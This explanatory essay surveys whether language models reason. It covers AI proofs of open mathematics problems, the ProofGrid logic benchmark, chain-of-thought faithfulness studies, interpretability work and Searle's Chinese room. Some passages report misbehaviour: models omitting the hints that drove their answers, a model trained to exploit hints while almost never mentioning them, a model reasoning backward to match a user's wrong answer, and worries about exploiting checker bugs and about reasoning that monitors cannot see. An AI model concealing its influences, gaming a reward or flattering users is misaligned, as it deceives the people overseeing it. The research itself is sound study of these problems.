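The last precaution guards against a model exploiting a bug in Lean instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that models had become very good at finding bugs, and some people wondered whether one might do this. Breitner, who wrote one of the two verified checkers, had not seen a model try it without being asked.

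The hypothesis is therefore proved, but nobody can yet read the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt to write it out passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

### A new answer or a new method

All three answers were new, so the systems can't have retrieved them, but the methods weren't necessarily new. The tools in the unit distance proof were already in the literature, and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*).

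Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine outside mathematicians, suggests a way to measure how much was new. Imagine giving experts the shortest set of hints that would let them reconstruct a proof. If the hints take k bits and the experts then need time t, the difficulty is something like

2ᵏ + t

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possible sets. Ten bits of hints mean about a thousand possible sets, and forty bits mean about a trillion. Gowers's first two hints for the unit distance proof are to look for a counterexample and to generalize the standard construction. A third hint, from Sawin, is to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping certain primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related problem, which needed several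 surprising ideas.

Short hints can still be hard to think of. Most people were trying to prove the conjecture, not refute it. Sawin points out that the natural generalization gives exactly Erdős's old bound in any one number system, so nothing suggests trying a series of them. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and failed. He had thought of increasing the degree but found the idea "very scary" because such constructions often fail. He warns that people are tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. Arul Shankar thinks the result shows that models can have original ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample in about the time the nine spent studying it, but that nobody had a reason to assemble one.

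These views are more compatible than they seem. The model found a combination of known tools that specialists had missed or avoided, and whether that is a new method depends on how novel a combination must be to count as one. The combination was at least useful elsewhere. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), which appeared later the same month, cites the nine mathematicians' version of the proof.

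Gowers was relieved that the model had refuted the conjecture rather than proved it. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, but a computer could conceivably find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. The Riemann result weakens that reassurance because it is a proof. But an expert guided the work, and mathematicians can't say how much of it is new until they understand the argument. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That suggests it recombines a vast amount of existing work, but doesn't rule out new ideas.

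### Failed attempts and the help of a checker

Announcements of solved problems seldom include the failed attempts. Wood cautions that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI systems have produced supposed proofs that turned out to be wrong. Daniel Litt adds that the best autonomous results have come from running models on lists of problems, only some of which they solved. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving each of 400 problems would have about an 87% chance of solving at least one.

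The reported results for AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, include failures. Mathematicians had tried it on 67 problems by late May 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on 8. These were attempts to improve known solutions, so they are weak evidence of the success rate on famous conjectures.

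Many failures would show that a system is unreliable, but they wouldn't show that a success was a lucky guess. Someone who knows nothing can get about a quarter of the questions right on a multiple-choice test with four options, but nobody gets a correct proof of an open conjecture by guessing at random, even in thousands of attempts. Unreported failures therefore matter much more for deciding whether to use the system than for judging whether it reasoned when it succeeded.

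It also matters who rejects the wrong attempts, because a system that is usually wrong can end up with only correct results if a checker rejects every bad proof. All three problems allowed this kind of filtering. Quality can drop when developers publish without careful checking. In October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred AI results at once (377 by Quanta's count, mostly from a single prompt). Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complains of missing attribution and "retraction-worthy errors".

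The unit distance model does seem to have done some of the rejecting itself. Shankar, who read its written reasoning, says it went quickly through a wide range of ideas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. That fits the definition of reasoning that Nwadike and colleagues use, a search in which each result affects what to try next. But this is Shankar's interpretation of text the model wrote, and that text may not reflect everything that led to the answer.

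Even a perfect proof checker verifies only the version it is given, so a valid Lean proof can establish a theorem without showing that the written explanation published with it is correct. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of an earlier OpenAI result, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, did not correspond to the written proof published with it.

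### Whether people work differently

Mathematicians also combine known tools, try things that fail and publish only what worked. Litt compares the unit distance proof to Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which both solved well-known problems with short, clever arguments. Nobody concludes that Dvir and Huang were imitating because their proofs were short. Someone who dismisses the model's proof as recombination would have to dismiss much admired human work too.

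This is a good reply to the objection that recombination isn't reasoning, but it doesn't show that people and models work in the same way. Litt notes that people pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, while models work through lists. Gowers thinks models have an advantage on some kinds of problem because they have encyclopedic knowledge and can spend time on unlikely ideas. A person who found the same proof as a model after reading a tiny fraction of the literature it was trained on would have shown a more impressive ability to learn, though the proof itself would be no more impressive.

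The claim that these systems only repeat their training data no longer holds for mathematics. The unit distance result is the clearest evidence, because the model produced the proof without an expert guiding it. A mixture of partial rules like the one Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic could explain a high score on familiar problems, but it is hard to see how it could produce a long, correct argument that nobody had made before.

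### The Fields medallists' declaration

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. They write that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

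The signatories' argument is partly about construct validity. Famous problems used to be a good measure of progress because nobody could solve one without new insight, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. If a system produces the solution without that process, the solution no longer guarantees that anyone understands more. The signatories add that companies often rush to announce results without isolating the new ideas or properly citing the earlier work behind them.

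In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and mathematicians may likewise interpret AI proofs together.

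The three results partly support each side. Tao could explain the Jacobian counterexample within days, and the nine mathematicians shortened the unit distance proof to a few pages. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof taught them anything about the problem. With the Riemann proof, mathematicians are so far certain of the result but have no explanation for it. But the declaration is mainly about what people gain from a solution. A proof that no human understands is poor evidence of human insight, but reasoning may still have produced it, so the declaration gives little support to critics who say the models only imitate.

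### Why this is not yet general intelligence

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, called the events of September "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", as De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math*. The comparison is useful but somewhat understates the new systems, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while OpenAI describes the model that solved the unit distance problem as general-purpose.

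Still, a general-purpose system's best results may not be typical of what it can do. OpenAI argues that the ability to hold a long argument together and connect distant ideas would also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. That is a plausible prediction, but mathematics is unusual in having exact questions and checkable proofs. The three results also came from different systems, one of them with months of expert help, so together they don't show the range of any one system's abilities.

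Solutions to open problems also count for little under several definitions of AGI. Chollet's definition divides by prior knowledge, which lowers the score of these systems because they succeeded partly by knowing so much. On the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use, mathematics is worth 10 points out of 100, and GPT-5 already had all 10 in 2025, so even proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its score.

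## Examining how the answer was produced

A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. To find out how it reached an answer, evaluators can grade each step of its argument, alter the steps to see whether the answer changes, or examine the computations inside the network.

### Proofs that a program can check

No program can reliably decide whether an argument in ordinary English is valid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, avoid this problem by asking models for proofs in a tiny formal language that the prompt explains. Most of the 15 tasks in their benchmark, ProofGrid, use propositional logic, which deals with statements built from "and", "or", "not" and "if". The basic statements are just letters, so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

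Suppose the premises are "A", "if A then B" and "not B, or C". The first two give B, and B combined with the third gives C. A model has to write out both steps, and a program rejects the proof if either doesn't follow.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models on the two proof-writing tasks below. The easier task has 400 problems, most with no more than three letters. Three letters allow only 2³ = 8 combinations of true and false, so even a problem that looks complicated has few cases to consider. The harder task has 300 problems that require more planning.

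| Model | Easier proofs, strict checking | Easier proofs, small errors repaired | Harder proofs, small errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 30% | 57% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 1% |

The repairs cover slips such as a missing bracket or "B and A" in place of "A and B". In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a correct plan in English but lost the point because it grouped "P and Q and R" as "(P and Q) and R" when the prompt had specified "P and (Q and R)". The repaired score is the better measure of reasoning, but the strict score is more useful to someone who needs a proof that a computer will accept.

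o4-mini's result is a warning about final answers. OpenAI had advertised a score of 99.5% for it on the 2025 AIME, but it failed 43% of the easier proofs even after repairs. The comparison is not quite fair, since o4-mini could run Python code for the AIME score and had to learn an unfamiliar notation for ProofGrid. Still, most of these proofs need only a few dozen lines.

### Errors the models could recognize

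In the harder task, a step may state anything that follows from up to five earlier statements, and a logic solver checks whether it follows. Arkoudas and Batzoglou added the limit after OpenAI's models tried to derive the conclusion from all the premises in a single line.

The best models did very well on problems where each fact led to the next in a long chain, but much worse on problems that hide a counting argument. None reached 40% on the hardest family, in which some premises require at least half of certain items to be selected and others allow at most half. Counting the selections shows that the premises conflict, but the translation into logic replaces the numbers with many small statements that look compatible. The solver has to rediscover the counting argument from those statements. Problem size doesn't explain the difficulty, because some of the easier families had larger problems.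 These failures differ from the ones on the Tower of Hanoi, where the method is a fixed routine and the difficulty is carrying it out for thousands of moves.

Many of the mistakes were elementary. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one faulty step from each logically incorrect proof by the strongest models and showed that step alone to the model that had written it. The models identified every step as wrong, gave suitable counterexamples, and rated most of the errors as trivial. They could evidently judge a single step but did not do so reliably while writing a whole proof.

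The error counts suggest that the models failed in different ways. A correct proof contains no invalid steps, so all of a model's logical errors must be in its failed proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro made at least 1,046 such errors in about 84 failed proofs, or roughly 12 per failure. GPT-5.2 made at least 138 in about 141, or roughly one per failure. Some of Gemini's errors probably followed from earlier ones, but many of its failed proofs still seem to have been badly wrong. Many of GPT-5.2's could have failed because of a single error.

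Grading also has to guard against shortcuts. In another ProofGrid task, models must find errors in 300 finished proofs, but 247 of the proofs are correct, so a model that approves every proof would score 82%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93% overall but 75% on the 53 faulty proofs, where models also had to locate the error. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 72% overall but only 17% on the faulty proofs.

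Even a valid proof doesn't show how the model arrived at its conclusion.

### Hints that change the answer

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers. They gave models the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that pointed to one option. The hint could be, for example, a remark that a Stanford professor favored that option, or a message that revealed the answer and said it had been obtained through unauthorized access. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful account should mention the hint. The researchers corrected for switches that happen by chance.

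Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both mentioned it less often on the harder questions. Claude's unfaithful accounts were longer on average than its faithful ones, at 2,064 tokens compared with 1,439, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

In another experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model only for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The model learned to exploit the hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six training environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

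People also leave out influences on their choices. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. So an unfaithful explanation doesn't rule out an ability to reason, though it is poor evidence of one.

The bigger objection is that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group METR, tried hints too complicated to use without working something out, and the models' written reasoning then nearly always revealed the hint. The low figures from Anthropic's study therefore apply to influences simple enough for a model to use without written steps, and may not apply to a long calculation.

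Researchers can also catch unfaithful reasoning without planting a hint. They might ask whether one river is longer than another, then ask whether the second is longer than the first. A model that answers "yes" both times, with a plausible argument for each, can't have derived both answers from the same facts. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), reasoning models are generally more faithful on such tests than ordinary language models, but not entirely faithful.

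### Cutting and corrupting the steps

A more direct test changes the written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer with only the first half of its reasoning, it probably did not need the second half. The results depended on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so nobody can assign a model a single level of faithfulness.

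Such tests have become harder to interpret because reasoning models check their work. A model that gives the right answer after someone inserts an error into its chain of thought may have ignored that text, which would be evidence that the text doesn't matter, or it may have noticed and corrected the error, which would be evidence of reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models mostly withstood such changes but reasoned less efficiently afterward. This suggests that the models at least sometimes corrected the error, since text they ignored should not have made them less efficient.

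A model's written reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained three small open models to write shorter reasoning. Faithfulness mostly dropped, but the reasoning remained about as useful for predicting how the models would answer related questions. Where it became less useful, the loss depended on how much the training had shortened the text rather than on its final length.

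### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A model that leaves out a step may have carried it out internally. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could not speak for much of his life but could reason as well as before. Similarly, a correct answer with no written steps doesn't show that the model looked it up.

A standard language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to choose each token, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential operations before it writes that token. Nwadike and colleagues argue that this rules out a search of unpredictable length. Writing intermediate tokens gets around the limit because each one becomes input for the next pass through the layers. In an idealized setting, a model can carry out any computation if it can write as many intermediate tokens as the computation has steps.

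The silent share of the work is growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, compared how well models reason without written steps with the quality of their pretraining. They measured that quality by perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8, and the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing. Some changes to the network's design also helped.

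Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. They treat both abilities as imperfect signs of how easily people can monitor a model, but expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped transformer". A network of this kind sends its data through the same layers several times. If the report is right, the number of layers limits Astra's silent reasoning less than it would in a standard model.

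Nwadike and colleagues recommend judging reasoning by the written steps, but better models may need fewer of them. Evaluators could at least inspect the compact notes Astra wrote in the ARC-AGI-3 games, which they can't do with a plan that stays inside the network.

### The "mirage" experiment

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that even plausible written steps may only imitate reasoning. They trained small language models from scratch on artificial data, so they knew exactly which examples the models had learned from.

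The data consisted of short strings of letters and two operations. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns LIFE into YVSR. The other moves the last letter to the front, which turns LIFE into ELIF. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and to write down the intermediate string as well as the answer.

The models were perfectly accurate on the kinds of problem they had practiced. But when the researchers trained a model on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested it on the fourth, it almost never got the whole chain right, even though it had practiced each operation in other pairs. The models also failed on strings of an unfamiliar length. A little extra training on the new problems quickly raised accuracy. Zhao and colleagues interpret this improvement as widening the range of familiar patterns, not as learning to reason.

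Some models reached the right answer through the wrong steps. The two operations give the same result in either order: LIFE becomes RYVS through either YVSR or ELIF. A model that applied them in the wrong order could therefore get full marks on a test that checks only final answers.

One objection is that these models were tiny. The main one had only four layers and was trained only on letter strings, so little in its training would have taught it a general way of combining operations. Large language models are trained on a huge variety of problems, and that variety may teach them to combine methods. After reinforcement learning, for example, the model that Jiang and Zhai trained on puzzles about people in a line also improved on relations it had not practiced. OpenAI's proof about unit distances is even harder to reconcile with the idea that such models fail on every new combination.

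Defenders of the mirage view can reply that nobody knows exactly what a large model was trained on, so its successes may be closer to its training data than they look. That is possible for many benchmark questions but less plausible for an open problem. The experiment shows that a network can produce convincing steps without having a general method, but not how often large models do this.

### A board inside the network

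Interpretability researchers study the computations inside neural networks, so they can test directly whether a model uses a particular method. An influential early example used Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip lines of their opponent's discs.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. It never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%. When the researchers removed every game with a particular opening move from the training data, the network still predicted legal moves in those games almost perfectly, so it had not simply memorized games.

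They then trained probes, which are small programs that predict a piece of information from a network's internal values. The probes identified the contents of each square with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for a network with random parameters. But information can be present in a network without affecting what it does, so the researchers altered the internal values to change a disc on the board they encoded. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. Othello-GPT was therefore using something like a board, as the mechanistic criterion for reasoning requires.

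A later analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), complicates this result. It found that the network worked out the board with many narrow rules, each of which applied only to certain squares and patterns of moves. A network can therefore use a collection of partial rules to produce an accurate picture of a situation.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". It could have produced this answer by recalling a link between the two cities or by first working out that Dallas is in Texas.

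Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore built a substitute for parts of the network out of "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognizable idea. They then traced how the features affected one another and the answer:

1. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activated features that favor naming a capital city.
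3. Together, these two groups activated features that favor the word "Austin".

To test this account, they suppressed the Texas features and inserted the California features that a similar prompt about Oakland had activated. The model then answered "Sacramento". Inserting features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople".

The swaps are strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate result. If it had relied only on a stored link between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas with California shouldn't have led it to Sacramento. But the researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step one, so the model was both working out the answer and taking a shortcut to it.

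Two fixed steps are far from the adaptive search that Nwadike and colleagues call reasoning. The example shows that language models sometimes combine facts internally, but it provides little evidence about long proofs.

The same study found a mismatch between the model's arithmetic and its explanation. To add 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's writing, separately from its own way of adding.

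In another test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down. The user claimed to have worked it out and gotten 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3, but the model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. The features showed that the model had worked backward from the user's answer to find a value that would fit. The researchers could trace the hint's influence through the network, while Chen and colleagues had to infer it from changed answers.

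### Watching larger models make up their minds

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to two larger reasoning models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers used probes to predict each model's final answer while it was still writing out its reasoning.

On easier questions from MMLU, the probes could often predict the answer long before the text revealed it. Much of the later text therefore looked like reasoning toward an answer that was already set. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, the answer formed more gradually as the model wrote. Stopping the model once the probe was confident reduced the number of tokens by up to 80% on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

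The probes can't show how the model arrived at its early answer, or whether it was usefully checking that answer afterward. But the difference between the two tests fits METR's result with complicated hints. Written reasoning seems to matter most on problems that a model can't solve without it, which are also the problems from which an evaluator can learn the most about the model's reasoning.

### Whether partial rules can add up to reasoning

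Researchers looking inside these networks have found many partial rules. Nikankin and colleagues found that the arithmetic they studied relied on many rules of thumb, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of adding was similar. Critics can fairly ask whether a system made of such parts reasons at all.

Simple parts alone don't show that a model is imitating rather than reasoning. No single brain cell understands addition, and the method of carrying consists of a small table and one rule. The way the parts work together is what matters. In Nikankin and colleagues' models, the rules all contributed directly to the final answer at once. In the Dallas example, one group of features produced a result that another group used, and changing that result changed the answer in a predictable way. The second arrangement is closer to what people mean by reasoning, because the same later step still works when a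 different U.S. state is substituted.

A model that writes out its reasoning can follow a general method even if each step comes from a collection of partial rules. Suppose a model uses such rules to add two digits but writes out a long sum one column at a time, with the carries. Its rules have to cover only the small number of possible columns, and the written procedure works for numbers of any length. If each column is right 99.9% of the time, a twenty-digit sum will be right about 98% of the time (0.999^20).

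People also rely on paper for long sums, and nobody takes that as proof that they can't add. This is a reply to the criticism that the general method belongs to the text and the network only fills in the next line. A stronger criticism is that the model is following a procedure it learned from its training text. That is true of column addition, but neither this criticism nor the studies of arithmetic and capital cities explain how a model chooses a promising idea when it has no fixed procedure.

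### How much these methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases it captured just part of the mechanism, since the features only approximate the original network. The published examples are mostly successes, so they may make the rest of the model seem more orderly than it is.

The length of modern models' reasoning is another obstacle. The Dallas analysis explains the choice of one word after a short prompt. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 averaged over 16,000 tokens on Jiang and Zhai's longest puzzles, and each token required a separate computation. Probes can track a few quantities through text that long, but they show what the model has concluded rather than how it did so.

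Outsiders can add hints or ask for formal proofs when testing any model they can query, but they can trace features only in open models. A finding about an open model, or about an older one like Claude 3.5 Haiku, may not hold for a system that sets a new benchmark record.

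## What researchers mean by understanding

Even a complete account of a network's computations might not settle whether the model understands anything, because researchers disagree about what understanding is. Suppose a model answers every question about coconuts correctly but has never had any contact with one. Two researchers could still disagree about whether it understands the word "coconut" if one requires only correct use and the other also requires a link to actual coconuts. Further tests won't settle this, because they disagree about what "understand" means. A test could show who was right if they agreed on the meaning but expected the model to fail different questions.

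Real disputes about whether models understand language mix disagreement about the models with disagreement about the word "understand". A 2022 survey asked language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*). Because "non-trivial" is vague, we can't tell how much of that split was about models and how much was about the word.

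All of this concerns understanding in the machine. The Fields medallists' declaration was about something else, the understanding that people gain from a proof.

### Searle's Chinese room

In the 1970s, a team at Yale wrote a program that answered questions about short stories. A story might describe a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A person asked whether he ate it will say no, although the story doesn't say so. The program could draw similar conclusions from stored information about restaurants. Some AI researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the stories.

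The philosopher John Searle tried to refute them with a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines himself locked in a room while people outside send in batches of Chinese characters. He knows no Chinese and identifies the characters only by their shapes, but an English rulebook tells him which ones to send back. Unknown to him, the batches contain background information, a story and questions about it, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's answers. He also answers questions about English stories, which he does understand, and to someone outside, both sets of answers look equally good.

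Searle argues that by following the rulebook in his imagined room, he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, yet he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. In his terms, a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols) but no semantics (meaning). Block's lookup machine can only retrieve stored replies, but Searle's rulebook can contain any program, so his argument applies to cleverer programs too.

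Searle expected people to object that understanding comes in degrees. He agrees that it does, and says he understands English well, French less well and German even less. But he thinks a programmed computer, like a car or an adding machine, understands nothing.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the stored characters and the scratch paper. The whole system may understand Chinese even though he does not, just as a person understands English even though no single neuron in their brain does.

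Searle answers that he could memorize the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system, but he still wouldn't know that the Chinese word for "hamburger" refers to hamburgers.

Supporters of the systems reply deny that memorizing a program turns the person into the system. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the AI researcher John McCarthy calls the person Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll. Mr. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy contends that Dr. Jekyll does if certain other conditions for understanding are met.

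The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a related argument by the philosopher David Cole. If someone outside the room asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will come from the program and its data, and won't reflect Searle's own height or breakfast. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is apparently someone other than Searle, so we can't tell from his lack of understanding whether that someone exists.

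This seems a good reply to the claim that Searle has proved there is no understanding in the room, but it doesn't show that there is any. Searle complains that his opponents assume the system must understand because it gives the right answers, which is the inference he disputes.

Supporters of the robot reply concede that the room doesn't understand Chinese but think a computer with a body could. If a robot with a camera and arms could see, pick up and cook hamburgers, its word for "hamburger" would be connected to actual hamburgers. Searle responds by putting himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and sees only more characters. He also points out that anyone who gives this reply has already conceded that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding.

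The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection to the world, which leaves open whether another kind would work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor later changed his mind about this version of the reply and argued instead that Searle's set-up doesn't count as running the program. But his original objection still seems fair, because a thought experiment about one arrangement can't rule out all the others.

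### Understanding without consciousness

Thirty years after his 1980 argument, Searle said its conclusion was about consciousness as well as meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument doesn't directly support the claim about consciousness. Someone could hold that a program creates understanding without conscious experience, and a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding a sentence. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also treats consciousness as unnecessary for understanding language.

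Some philosophers, such as Terry Horgan, agree with Searle that real meaning requires conscious states. The encyclopedia describes a case that makes this hard to accept. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you answer 12, but you consciously experienced hearing "10 and 14". If understanding depends on experience, you misunderstood the question even though you responded correctly.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody can observe another person's experience. If understanding required experience, we couldn't distinguish people who understand English from beings who behave identically but experience nothing. We say toddlers understand certain words because of how they respond, and we teach them language on the same basis. A benchmark score isn't evidence for or against experience, and none of the positions below depends on whether models are conscious.

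### The octopus and the parrot

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) base their argument about natural language understanding on definitions of form and meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent behind it, or what the speaker wants to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

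The intent behind "Open the window!" involves an actual window. A system trained only on text is given many expressions but never an intent. Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn how the two are related, however much text it is trained on.

They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps into the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

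The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes how to build a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that in similar conversations. A finds the reply meaningful, but Bender and Koller say A is supplying all the meaning. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what sticks or bears are.

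Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current model could easily give sensible advice, since people have written a lot about bears. Sensible advice wouldn't refute their argument, because they predict only that a system trained on form would fail a "sufficiently sensitive" test. But if a system learned accurate translation from separate collections of text in two languages, they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, so a critic can fairly ask what success they would accept as evidence of understanding.

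The argument also covers fewer systems than people often suppose. Bender and Koller say that it doesn't apply to training data that contains more than form, such as text paired with photographs. They also expect that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub would fail if asked to run a program. But they grant that the code includes tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, and that a learner equipped to interpret these tests would have some access to what programs do. Recent models that train on images, or on the results of running their code, have had at least some of the information beyond form that the octopus lacked.

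Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made a similar charge famous in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" refers to the chance involved in picking each word. As Piantadosi and Hill (2022) describe it in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, the charge is that these models have no access to the intentions of the people who wrote their training text and intend nothing by their own words. The 2021 paper's recommendations are mostly about other matters, such as the environmental impact of large models and careful documentation of their training data.

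In public debate, people who call a model a parrot often mean that it can only repeat what it has read. Models' solutions to open problems in mathematics contradict that claim, but they don't show that models have intentions, because a system might produce a new proof without meaning anything by it. Piantadosi and Hill reply that models, unlike parrots, have rich internal states that cause what they write, and probably do some implicit planning. If an intention is just an internal state that represents what to say and guides the writing, models may well have some. If it also requires wanting someone to understand, neither side has shown how to test for it.

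### Meaning from the relations between concepts

Bender and Koller assume that meaning requires a connection to something outside language. Piantadosi and Hill reject this assumption, because many words are meaningful without referring to anything. People can think about an "aphid-sized accordion", although none exists, and about a "perpetual motion machine", although none is possible. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but people understood both terms before they knew that, so the meanings can't just be the planet.

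Even ordinary objects cause trouble for the idea that reference determines meaning. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be bigger than a house or exist only online. You have never seen such stamps, yet you would recognize them, because a stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. Its meaning depends on its relations to payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. The physics equation

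force = mass × acceleration

works in a similar way. It doesn't fully define any of its three terms, but it relates them, and most people who use it couldn't say much more about what mass ultimately is.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can teach such relations because people's concepts shaped the text. They compare this with working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produces them. They also cite experiments on color words, which found that a model trained only on text had learned much of how colors relate, such as which are similar. Other work found that a few examples connecting words to the real world were enough for language models to match up the rest. This suggests that the octopus might need to see only a few objects before it could use much of its knowledge of words on land.

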